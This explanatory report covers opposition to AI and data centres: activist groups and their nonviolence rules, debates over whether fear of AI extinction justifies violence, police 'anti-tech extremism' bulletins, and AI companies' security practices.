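Opponents of data centres have no shared leadership that could set or enforce rules. Hundreds of local groups were active in 42 US states by the end of 2025, according to figures in The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). Most of what they do is ordinary local politics. AlgorithmWatch's *How to Resist Data Centers*, a guide for Europeans, recommends requesting planning records and demanding public hearings before construction starts. Campaigners in Uruguay went to court and learned that a planned Google data centre would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google then agreed to make it smaller and cool it without water, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026).

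Artists' campaigns are just as loosely organised. More than 10,000 people signed an October 2024 statement against unlicensed AI training, and in February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album to protest against a British plan to relax copyright. Because a petition has no members, its organisers cannot expel anyone. But artists who hope to be paid by AI companies need those companies to survive.

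Anti-Tech Revolution has the most extreme aim of the five. According to Wikipedia's *Anti-Tech Resistance*, it started in France in 2022 under that name and wants people to return to pre-industrial technology, but is known only for legal activism. Its new name is also the title of a 2016 book by Ted Kaczynski. In a press release, the group's Rennes branch criticized AI over greenhouse gases and the water that chip factories pollute. The group calls itself "above-ground", which describes only how its own members work. PauseAI and Stop AI go further by promising to condemn violence by anybody.

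### The alarm over a Stop AI co-founder

In November 2025, Stop AI enforced its nonviolence rule against one of its founders, Kirchner. By its account, he assaulted another member who had refused him access to the group's money, and made statements renouncing nonviolence. The victim feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI companies' staff. Stop AI kept him from the money, expelled him and told the police. It says he accepted responsibility when members met him later that day.

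On the morning of Friday 21 November, members found Kirchner's home unlocked and empty, and they warned the big AI companies. Someone also called the police about a man who was allegedly threatening to hurt people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside and to take off their badges when they left. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity", according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, Goldman reported. The claims about what he intended come from former colleagues and callers and remain unproven.

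Stop AI took its nonviolence rule seriously enough to report Kirchner, one of its founders, to the police, which many political groups would hesitate to do. But Kirchner had publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and friends say they believed him. They also say he was under great strain and often spoke of his fear that AI would kill his sister. A signed pledge is weak evidence of what someone will do in a crisis. Expulsion protects a group's reputation and its other members, but it can also cut a troubled person off from the people most likely to calm him down. Stop AI seems to have understood this, since it used its public statement to tell Kirchner that its members cared about him.

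The groups had less evidence to judge Moreno-Gama by. He posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server in about two years and never held a role or attended an event, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). Moderators thought one message was ambiguous and warned him. In another, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act", which could be a threat or a call to attend a march. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When members firmly said yes, he stopped posting there.

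### The Zizians

People discussing violence and AI often mention the Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz. Several had spent time on the fringes of the Californian community that worries about AI. They feared AI too, but combined that fear with militant veganism and unusual theories about the mind.

American authorities have linked people in or near the group to several killings between 2022 and 2025. The dead include an elderly landlord in California, an associate's parents in Pennsylvania, and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Prosecutors brought murder charges in the deaths of the landlord and the agent, which remain accusations until a court rules on them.

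None of these alleged victims developed AI. The landlord had been in a rent dispute with his tenants, and the agent died in a shoot-out after a traffic stop. The group's best-known protest, in 2019, was against the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation close to people who work on AI safety. The case therefore doesn't belong in a count of attacks on AI. If the accusations are true, it is a warning about small, isolated circles whose members reinforce one another's most extreme ideas. The people most at risk from such a circle may be those who live near it.

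### Millions of grievances, very few attacks

Lubrano sorts grievances about technology into three dimensions. The material dimension concerns livelihoods, as when an illustrator loses commissions to an image generator. The ontological dimension concerns people's sense of who they are and their ties to each other and to nature. A translator who keeps her salary but only corrects a machine's drafts might feel this kind of loss. The existential dimension is the fear that technology will destroy humanity, and Lubrano thinks the most violent current has grown out of this fear.

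Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, whose "accountability gap" theory explains why angry people turn on visible targets, also argues that terrorism researchers have concentrated on how violent people might use AI and neglected what AI does to society. In his account, AI deprives people of work and status, gives states new powers of surveillance and killing, and harms some users directly. It does all this faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can respond, which he calls the "tempo problem". People then conclude that they have no lawful remedy, and a few turn to violence. He expects some of these attackers to have no link to the anarchist, eco-extremist or eco-fascist circles that Lubrano studies.

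Far more people share the grievances than carry out attacks. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans, or roughly 185 million adults, opposed building AI data centres in their area. Only two of the known attacks in the United States, those in Indianapolis and San Francisco, have good evidence of AI or data centres as a motive. That is about one attack for every 90 million opponents. At that rate, ten million new opponents would add about a tenth of an attack.

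Veilleux-Lepage accepts this. He says only that grievance is necessary for such violence, and that other things, such as a person's path into extremism, decide who acts. But most of the country has such a grievance, so it is little use for predicting who will attack. Grievance may not even be necessary, because someone in a psychotic crisis can fixate on AI without having lost anything to it.

The claim about closed remedies is easier to check, at least partly. AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* reports that Indiana campaigners had seen at least 13 proposed data centres rejected or withdrawn by December 2025. Somebody still fired at the Indianapolis councillor's house four months later. Veilleux-Lepage could answer that what matters is whether the gunman believed protest was useless. That may be so, but almost any attack would then fit the theory, because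 any attacker might have believed this.

### From extinction to violence

People who doubt that AI could cause extinction often say that anyone who really believed it would be attacking AI companies. The argument has four premises:

1. If companies keep making AI more capable, it will probably kill everyone.
2. People may use violence to prevent a harm that large.
3. Lawful methods will not prevent it in time.
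4. Violence against AI developers would prevent it, or at least make it much less likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than twenty years, accepts the first premise completely. After the attack on Altman's home, he wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) to explain why the conclusion doesn't follow. He spends most of the essay on the fourth premise.

Yudkowsky points out that AI companies compete for the same chips and researchers. If one company closed, the others would buy its chips and hire its staff. If a researcher died, somebody else would make their discoveries a few months later. Someone who stops a coal plant keeps some carbon out of the air for good, but closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity. If dangerous AI were five years away and that closure slowed progress by 5%, the delay would be about three months. Yudkowsky thinks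 it would be shorter, because doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the speed of research.

A three-month delay could matter if governments used it to agree on a ban, but the attack that caused the delay could ruin the movement's best chance of getting that agreement. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that attacks would turn AI safety from a policy debate into a security matter, and that officials would stop meeting campaigners. It also argues that companies would have an excuse to end outside audits and treat worried employees as suspects, and that China, whose cooperation any worldwide limit would need, would refuse to deal with a movement associated with violence.

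One reader of that essay objected that it discussed attacks on researchers, while saboteurs might prefer infrastructure. That objection is weaker than it looks, since sabotage has seldom stopped a profitable technology. The reader also argued that a violent faction could keep its distance from the mainstream, as some radical environmentalists have done. It is harder to dismiss the idea that this would protect the mainstream's reputation. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed studies of protest was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work, but put only a 40% chance on its backfiring.

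Yudkowsky's example for the third premise is nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to slow the spread of these weapons even though they were enemies. Many people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building them. Yudkowsky wants a similar treaty that would gather AI chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

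Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a treaty banning advanced AI development would rest on force. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and critics have accused him of inciting violence ever since. He answers that lawful force is predictable. A company that knows the law can obey it and avoid harm, but it can't protect itself by meeting the demands of every individual who might throw a firebomb. He also argues that a ban would have to apply worldwide, and that only states could enforce it on that scale.

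States do not always behave like this. One reader pointed out that Parliament took up arms against Charles I because the king was breaking the country's rules, and that people with no legal remedy will sometimes defend themselves. If governments refused to act on AI, Yudkowsky's case for leaving force to the state would lose some of its appeal, though he could still argue that violence can't work.

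That argument depends on facts that a desperate person may misjudge. Yudkowsky compares violence against AI executives to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, but a reader objected that the attacker probably saw Altman as part of the cause of the disease. Someone who thinks this way needs to be persuaded that the attack would fail. PauseAI makes a simpler argument, which would hold even if the attacks worked. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls the attacks on Altman "morally wrong".

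### Do the warnings themselves radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks these arguments miss the danger. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She accuses Elmore only of "raising the stakes about doom", not of advocating violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* makes the same case about Kirchner, who said that OpenAI would "kill everyone and every living thing on earth" and that this could justify almost anything he did.

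Yudkowsky replies that a society can't let its most unstable members decide what others may discuss, and that if the warnings are true, staying silent could lead to everyone's death. He thinks it is reasonable to ask a movement's leaders to tell their followers to behave, which the leaders already do, but unreasonable to expect them to succeed every time. He adds that some of AI's supporters taunt worried people for not being violent, and he thinks they do this because an attack would help their side.

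PauseAI claims that it makes violence less likely. It argues that without organised movements, frightened people would be alone, with nobody to urge restraint or offer them a peaceful way to act. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman something similar.

There isn't enough evidence to settle the dispute. Both men in the critics' examples had contact with groups that preached nonviolence, and for Kirchner, at least, that evidently wasn't enough. Nobody knows how many other people such groups have calmed, because a person who decides against violence rarely makes the news. The critics' claim is also hard to prove, since millions of people have heard that AI could end humanity and almost none have attacked anyone. Scientists and the heads of AI companies have given the same warning, so an anxious person could hear it without ever meeting an activist.

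What a movement tells people after warning them may matter more than the warning itself. Someone who believes that everyone will die within two years and that nothing can stop it is probably in more danger, and more of a danger to others, than someone who has the same fear but is due to meet a member of parliament next week. PauseAI's protest code includes a promise of "action over doom", so its organisers seem to see hopelessness as a risk. A narrow demand also gives people something achievable to work for. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a San Francisco march in July 2026 where marchers asked the head of every major AI company to commit to a pause if all the others did the same. Sloan joined that march but would not have joined one against AI in general.

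### What people say online and tell pollsters

The Soufan Center, a research organisation that studies extremism, followed discussion of data centres on X and Reddit from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, a small fraction of the opposition it recorded. The most common direct threats were against buildings and equipment. A small minority named councillors, planning officials or companies. Many other posts mentioned fire or killing without a specific target, and the researchers thought most of these were not credible.

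Threats came in short bursts, while ordinary opposition rose sharply in April 2026 and stayed higher. News events caused many of the peaks. In May, for example, Georgia residents' claims that a Meta construction site had polluted their drinking water spread widely after Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took them up.

The study tracked talk about data centres, so it would have missed much of what people say about extinction. Researchers also cannot easily see private chats, and some users disguise their threats with emojis and deliberate misspellings. A person who intends to attack may also say nothing in public. Still, the results count against the idea that opposition to data centres is generally violent. After the attack on Altman's home, the centre found a "limited but notable" number of messages supporting the attacker, far fewer than after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief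 executive in 2024.

The poll people quote most often on this subject is about that earlier killing. In December 2024, Emerson College found that 41% of American voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killer's actions acceptable, compared with 17% of all voters. The figure for young people is alarming, but it measures a reaction to one crime against an unpopular industry, and calling a killing acceptable is very different from being willing to commit one.

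Such polls can also overstate support. In 2022 the political scientist Sean Westwood and colleagues ran four survey experiments with 4,904 Americans and found that careless answers and vague questions inflated apparent support for partisan violence. The median estimate from earlier surveys was 18.5%, compared with 2.9% when the questions were clearer and the researchers accounted for inattentive respondents. No comparable poll seems to have covered attacks on AI companies.

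### Do militants help or hurt the moderates?

Social scientists call the influence of a movement's militant wing on its moderates the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the militants make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if the public blames the whole movement for what a few people do.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones in a 2022 study of 2,772 people. In two experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement. When the radical group used extreme tactics, people supported the moderate group more, apparently because it looked less radical by comparison. A radical group with extreme aims but ordinary tactics didn't have this effect.

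Evidence from a real campaign is consistent with this. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the disruption, and support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was small, and the study had no comparison group, so other events could have contributed to it. Stop AI has modelled itself partly on Just Stop Oil, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). In its proposal, Stop AI credits Just Stop Oil with ending new British oil and gas licences, although the Labour Party had promised this before it took office in 2024.

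Militants who increase support for moderates tend to lose support themselves. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking roads or damaging property, reduced support for the movement that carried them out. Both effects can occur if people can tell the groups apart, because they can then like the militants less and the moderates a little more.

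The public may have trouble telling AI protest groups apart. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and share part of their history, and some commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist" within days of his arrest. Elmore has good reason to turn away placards with blood on them, because her group benefits from being different from groups like Stop AI only if the public notices the difference.

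None of these studies tested anything as serious as a firebomb at somebody's home, either. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied a more violent case, the American riots of 1968, and estimated that they moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 percentage points. The comparison is loose because a riot involves far more people than a lone attack, but his finding gives moderates little reason to hope that an attempted murder would help them.

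### What could change the risk

Researchers mention job losses more than any other change. The Soufan Center expects the scale of violent resistance to become clearer as AI displaces more workers. Lost status may matter more than lost income. Veilleux-Lepage cites research by Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, who found that people's sense of falling in status predicted support for the radical right better than their economic position did. A laid-off programmer with savings could therefore be angrier than a poorer worker who never expected much from the job. However, Gidron and Hall studied voting, and most people who feel they have lost status never hurt anyone.

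A disaster caused by AI would give opponents real victims to point to, and critics could no longer call the danger imaginary. But it wouldn't necessarily lead to violence. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, tens of thousands of people marched peacefully in Washington within six weeks, and regulators stopped licensing new reactors for a time. The accident made lawful protest more effective. A disaster would be more likely to lead to violence if governments did nothing in response.

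Some historical evidence suggests that attacks become more likely when lawful channels are blocked. According to the Lowy Institute, the Luddites first asked for negotiations and regulation, and some began breaking machines only after these efforts repeatedly failed. In 1977, police killed one man and wounded more than 100 people at a protest against a nuclear reactor at Creys-Malville in France, and parts of the movement afterwards turned to sabotage. *You can't trust violence* offers the hunch that movements usually become violent because of violence against their members, though it also mentions counterexamples such as the bombing of abortion clinics.

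Opponents of data centres still have many lawful ways to fight them, and they are winning. New York has adopted the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centres, and voters in Monterey Park, California, banned them permanently. *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* cites a count of $156 billion in American projects that local opposition blocked or stalled in 2025. Congress could remove some of these options by stopping states from regulating AI. It considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

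These victories do little for someone who fears extinction, because a company that can't build in New York can build in another state or country. Such a person wants an international agreement, which is much harder to get than a town council vote. Talks on an agreement would give PauseAI something concrete to offer its most frightened members, but if governments ruled one out, the group would have to keep those members peaceful without it.

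## How police and companies respond, and the dispute over "anti-tech extremism"

American police and intelligence analysts have begun to treat hostility to technology as a security threat in its own right. WIRED revealed this on 26 May 2026 in a report by Daniel Boguslaw. He had obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*. Fusion centres are offices where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. They spread across the country after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

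### What the documents contain

New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau made the broadest forecast. Riethmüller, in *Internal documents*, quotes its warning that new AI could create a "chaotic atmosphere" within five years. The bureau thought this might fuel large protests that turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity", especially in big cities. The forecast has so many conditions and covers such a long period that it would be hard to prove wrong. Gizmodo reports that the bureau also cited the case of the blogger known as Ziz, although none of the people her associates allegedly killed worked on AI.

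Analysts in Virginia warned that anti-government extremists who believe conspiracy theories might watch technology sites or do "pre-operational planning" there. According to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*, the behaviours listed as suspicious include taking photographs, observing security arrangements and attending demonstrations. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) adds monitoring a data centre. An arsonist might do all of these things before an attack, but so might a resident collecting evidence about noise for a planning hearing.

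Other documents covered demonstrations against Tesla, critical remarks at council and school meetings, and a non-profit's video about the harm data centres do. One document, from a private company that monitors social media for the authorities, described a Discord server where people called for violence against technology executives and power plants. Police have an obvious reason to look into that server, but it is hard to see why they would look into the video.

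### The Philadelphia bulletin

The fullest public example is a bulletin dated 4 December 2025 from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) made it public the following June. The centre's analysts wrote that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres, and that local opposition could grow around three proposed sites.

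They named four short-term signs of a rising threat:

- more disruptive "First Amendment activity", meaning speech and protest that the US Constitution protects
- small acts of vandalism
- online calls to boycott or protest against data centres
- extensive criticism of higher electricity bills

Only the vandalism is clearly a crime.

The analysts relied on news articles, a journal article and DHS reports on material anyone could find online. They quoted an anonymous post on an anarchist blog that called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and ended with "ATTACK!" repeated three times. They also quoted a Facebook meme about feeling "morally obligated to sabotage" data centres. The Intercept found other copies of the meme unconnected to any particular site, but the analysts reported that commenters on the local copy had discussed a proposed Amazon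 data centre as a "potential target", which makes that copy more worrying than the joke alone.

The analysts had only "medium confidence" in the threat and admitted they had no specific information about any plan to attack a site near Philadelphia, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026). They also predicted that extremists would eventually break into data centres' computers for information or money, which sounds more like ordinary cybercrime.

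### The link to NSPM-7

Critics connect the new label with National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which President Donald Trump signed in September 2025 to counter domestic terrorism and organised political violence. The New American's *Feds Targeting "Anti-Tech Extremism" as AI Backlash Spreads* describes the memorandum as directing the Justice Department to target people with "anti-American", "anti-Christian" and "anti-capitalism" beliefs. The memorandum presents these beliefs as common threads in recent political violence, so its defenders can say that it still targets violence. Hostility to technology is not among the beliefs it lists.

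Nothing public shows that the memorandum prompted the Philadelphia bulletin or the New York forecast, and fusion centres were watching protest movements long before 2025. Two details hint at a link. The Philadelphia analysts finished their bulletin ten weeks after Trump signed the memorandum, and the blog they quoted calls itself anti-capitalist. The memorandum may matter more after a bulletin is issued, because it gives federal investigators a reason to take an interest in someone a local analyst has described as an anti-capitalist opponent of AI.

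### The case for watching

Officials can point to real attacks. Arsonists who named AI data centres among their reasons blacked out part of Berlin in January 2026, and in April someone shot at an Indianapolis councillor's house four days before the firebomb at Sam Altman's home. The Soufan Center has also found hundreds of threatening posts about data centres. The Philadelphia analysts warned of a danger before all three attacks and can fairly say they saw it coming, although their bulletin was about data centres around Philadelphia and the two American attacks were on homes in other cities.

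Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, also said such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not characterise lawful activity or protected speech as criminal. A bulletin can help guards at the region's 16 or so data centres without anyone investigating protesters. If analysts waited until they knew of a specific plot, they might not have time to warn anyone. The FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other serious crimes.

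A separate category could also improve the statistics, because existing databases misclassify many anti-technology attacks, as Mauro Lubrano has complained. Better counts would show whether the violence is growing.

### The case against the label

Police could investigate attacks on data centres without the new "anti-tech extremism" label. In 2020 the FBI and DHS published definitions of five categories of domestic terrorism, and an arsonist at a data centre could fit the environmental, anti-government or "all other" category. Critics can therefore argue that the new label mainly affects people who have done nothing illegal.

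Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that intelligence reports have a history of treating protest, or just strong opinions, as a step towards violence. He called reports of suspicious activity "incredibly unreliable" because they often describe vague or innocent behaviour and let officers see what they want to see. Fusion centres have warned police about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups including opponents of fracking.

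Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, made a similar criticism of the bulletin, saying that police were trying to "hype up the threat where there may be no threat at all". He objected to analysts placing ordinary complaints beside talk of nuclear material, and he fears that the scrutiny will discourage people from speaking publicly about data centres. The right-wing magazine The New American has attacked the "anti-tech extremism" label as firmly as the left-wing Intercept has.

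Some critics go further and say that heavy-handed policing could lead to violence. Computing reports experts' warnings that it could deepen distrust of the authorities. Parts of the French anti-nuclear movement turned to sabotage after police killed a protester in 1977, which gives the idea some support. But nobody accused of attacking AI is known to have given police monitoring as a reason. The argument about free speech is stronger, because a resident who stays away from a hearing for fear of ending up in a police file is harmed whether or not violence follows.

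On the public evidence, the Philadelphia analysts had reason to warn colleagues about the blog and the comments on the meme, but no good reason to list complaints about electricity bills as a sign of danger.

### What police arrested protesters for

Most people American police have arrested in disputes over data centres were not accused of anything resembling extremism. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers Is Astounding*, counted at least 37 arrests at data-centre protests between January and early August, plus 12 other occasions when police stepped in to keep protesters or speakers away from officials. The real totals are probably higher, because the count depends on news coverage. Morales (2026), in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting against data centers*, notes that most of those arrested were peaceful and had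 broken only "petty rules".

In Hobart, Indiana, Pablo Payan, a maintenance manager, refused to identify himself for the record before speaking at a May meeting about an Amazon data centre. Police began to escort him out, and he says they arrested him when he asked why. He was charged with criminal trespass and disorderly conduct. In Claremore, Oklahoma, a man was charged with trespassing after he spoke a few seconds past his three-minute limit at a council meeting, according to 404 Media's *Man Opposing Data Center Arrested for Speaking Slightly Too Long*.

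A case in Dixon, Illinois, is more serious. The Blaze's *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes*, a sympathetic opinion column, describes a resident who used Facebook to organise a protest outside the home of a former state representative who was promoting a data centre site. Police arrested the resident 12 hours later, and he faces felony charges of intimidation and stalking, which remain unproven. The columnist says police produced no credible evidence that anyone planned violence.

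Councils may set time limits, and officers may usually remove someone who ignores them, so some of these arrests were probably lawful. Police also have more reason to act against a crowd outside a home than against a long speech at a meeting, especially after the Indianapolis shooting. In 1988 the Supreme Court let towns ban picketing aimed at a single house. Even so, arrest is the harshest response available to an officer when a man talks a few seconds too long.

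Arrests like these could also distort assessments of the threat. If an analyst counted them as evidence of growing militancy, a council that enforced its speaking rules more strictly would appear to face more extremists. There is no sign that anyone has done this yet, but the phrase "disruptive First Amendment activity" is vague enough to allow it.

### Ten attackers among a million critics

Suppose that a million people criticise AI and ten of them will one day attack someone or something. Police have a test that is right 99% of the time, both for future attackers and for everyone else. It would find 9.9 of the ten attackers on average, which sounds excellent. But it would also wrongly flag 1% of the 999,990 people who will never attack anyone, or about 10,000 people. The chance that a flagged person is really a future attacker would be about one in a thousand:

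$$\frac{10 \times 0.99}{10 \times 0.99 \; + \; 999{,}990 \times 0.01} \approx 0.1\%$$

The test does badly because future attackers are so rare. A more accurate one would help, but it would have to be extraordinarily accurate:

| How often the test is right | Attackers found | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | About 100,000 | About 11,000 |
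| 99% | 9.9 | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 9.99 | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| 99.99% | Nearly 10 | About 100 | About 10 |
| 99.999% | Nearly 10 | About 10 | About 1 |

For half of its flags to be right, the test could make only one mistake in 100,000. No known method of predicting political violence is close to that accurate. Spending one eight-hour day on each of the 10,000 people in the second row would take 80,000 hours, or about a year's work for 40 officers.

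The problem is worse in practice than in the example. If a test that is 99% accurate were applied to the roughly 185 million American adults who oppose a data centre in their area, it would flag about 1.85 million of them.

The Philadelphia indicators are also far cruder than the imaginary test. If one critic in ten complains about electricity bills, that indicator alone would flag 100,000 of every million critics, and it might still miss the attackers. Prosecutors attribute writings to Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the Altman attack, and the published extracts are about human extinction and don't mention electricity bills.

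Prediction works much better if police start with people who have done something alarming. Suppose that 1,000 of the million critics have threatened a particular person or building, and that five of the ten future attackers are among them. A test that is right only 90% of the time would find four or five attackers and wrongly flag about 100 people. That is roughly 22 innocent people for each attacker, compared with about 1,000 for the far better test applied to everyone. But police would miss the five attackers who never made a threat.

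Friends and fellow campaigners may notice some of those five. When the protest group Stop AI feared that its co-founder might become violent, its members went to the police. People are less likely to do that if they think the police suspect the whole movement.

### How AI companies protect themselves

Companies have to make similar judgements, sometimes within seconds. On 15 April 2026, five days after the Altman attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The guard could not have known at first whether this was a warning or a threat. The incident ended without violence, according to *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by The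 Currency.

Anthropic's job notices show how one AI company organises its protection. *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* describes a team that protects the company's people, buildings and operations around the world. Its tasks include tracking "geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism, insider risk" and governments that target the AI industry. *Protective Intelligence Analyst* describes a job assessing "persons of concern" for signs that they are moving towards violence and for mitigating factors.

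In September 2026 Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an "extensive monitoring system" to track activists who oppose rapid AI development. He called part of its approach "pre-crime", a term from a Philip K. Dick story in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. His evidence was a job notice much like the first one and a podcast interview with Anthropic's security managers.

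In the podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described an executive's visit to a large city. Samdesk, a risk-detection company, gave his team about an hour's notice that protesters had moved a demonstration forward. The team changed the executive's route and used a hotel's service entrance. One goal stated in the interview was to move from reacting to events to "proactive and predictive and preventative" work.

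Anthropic didn't respond to Boguslaw's questions. In July, it had told *The Wall Street Journal*, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", which lets it notice early when someone's behaviour is escalating. The *Journal* reported that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it took to the police.

This evidence shows that Anthropic monitors public protests near its executives and keeps records on individuals whose behaviour worries it, as most large companies with threatened executives probably would. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic keeps files on people merely for opposing AI. But the notices list activism beside terrorism without exempting peaceful protest, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly what it records about lawful campaigners or how long it keeps the information. Because the First Amendment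 restricts governments, not private companies, campaigners have fewer legal remedies against a company's file than against a police file.

### When a company reports its own users

An AI company can also read threats that people type into its chatbot. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) recounts a 2025 case uncovered by *The San Francisco Standard*. Anthropic told police that a user had written to Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, "in his sights". Police did not arrest or charge the user, who later told the *Standard* that he had been joking.

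Unlike a complaint about electricity bills, this was an explicit threat to a named person, and few companies would ignore it. Anthropic then refused to give police the messages, citing its own policy, which is harder to defend. The refusal protected some of the user's privacy, but officers had to rely on the company's summary to judge whether the threat was a plan or a bad joke.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the *Standard* that companies face significant liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. He expects them to report too many users as they "become more hated", even when they know that some of those users don't deserve police attention. Companies have reason to do this because if they fail to report a real attacker, an executive may be killed and they may lose a lawsuit, while a mistaken report mostly harms the innocent user. If one user in a million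 made such a joke each year, a chatbot with 100 million users would produce 100 cases a year.

Boguslaw also worries about a campaign for the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the designation because it considers AI vital to national security and the economy. Boguslaw argues that the designation would give AI companies more government intelligence and more influence over whom agencies regard as a threat. It could also speed up warnings about real attacks, so a clear rule barring agencies from passing on information about lawful protest may be the better safeguard.

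The companies still rely on guards for much of their daily protection. In the late summer of 2026, the guards who patrol OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike over pay, and Anthropic advised its staff to work from home. The president of the guards' union asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. The job notice that Boguslaw found for an intelligence specialist listed a salary of at least $180,000 a year.

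### Two hundred accounts on X

Some people doubt that the opposition to data centres is American. On 28 August 2026 the social network X announced that it had found about 200,000 fake accounts with suspected links to China. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that about 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy policy. Data centres were therefore at most a minor interest of whoever ran the network.

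X said the accounts were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", but did not say they had succeeded (quoted in TechSpot, *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears about*, 2026). Days later, a researcher at Clemson University found that most of the accounts had received no engagement at all (Stan, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, 2026). X's owner, Elon Musk, builds AI data centres, so the company isn't a neutral observer.

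The discovery still deserves attention. China competes with the United States in AI and would benefit if Americans built fewer data centres. States have hidden behind activists before. US prosecutors allege that Russian military intelligence did so with the hacktivist group CARR. X can see only its own platform, and there may be larger networks nobody has found. Even posts that nobody likes or shares can turn up in the answers of chatbots that search the web.

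But a foreign government that wants to divide Americans will usually join an argument they are already having, because that is easier than starting one. Fake accounts would probably appear whether Americans or a foreign government started the movement, so finding them is almost no evidence of where it began. The suspect accounts are also few, about one for every 925,000 American adults who oppose a data centre nearby.

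Protesters who turn up in person are better evidence because they can't be bots. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* reports about a dozen people at a protest in Atlanta, some of whom had travelled from small towns where companies are building the largest data centres. About 50 came to one in the Californian desert, where it was over 100 degrees Fahrenheit. If those two turnouts were typical, the 142 protests drew between 1,700 and 7,100 people in total, which is modest for a national movement.

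A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) complains that America's elites refuse to believe ordinary people could rationally decide to oppose data centres. Foreign money or agents behind the local groups would be real evidence for the elites' view, but 200 accounts with hardly any readers don't show that either was involved.
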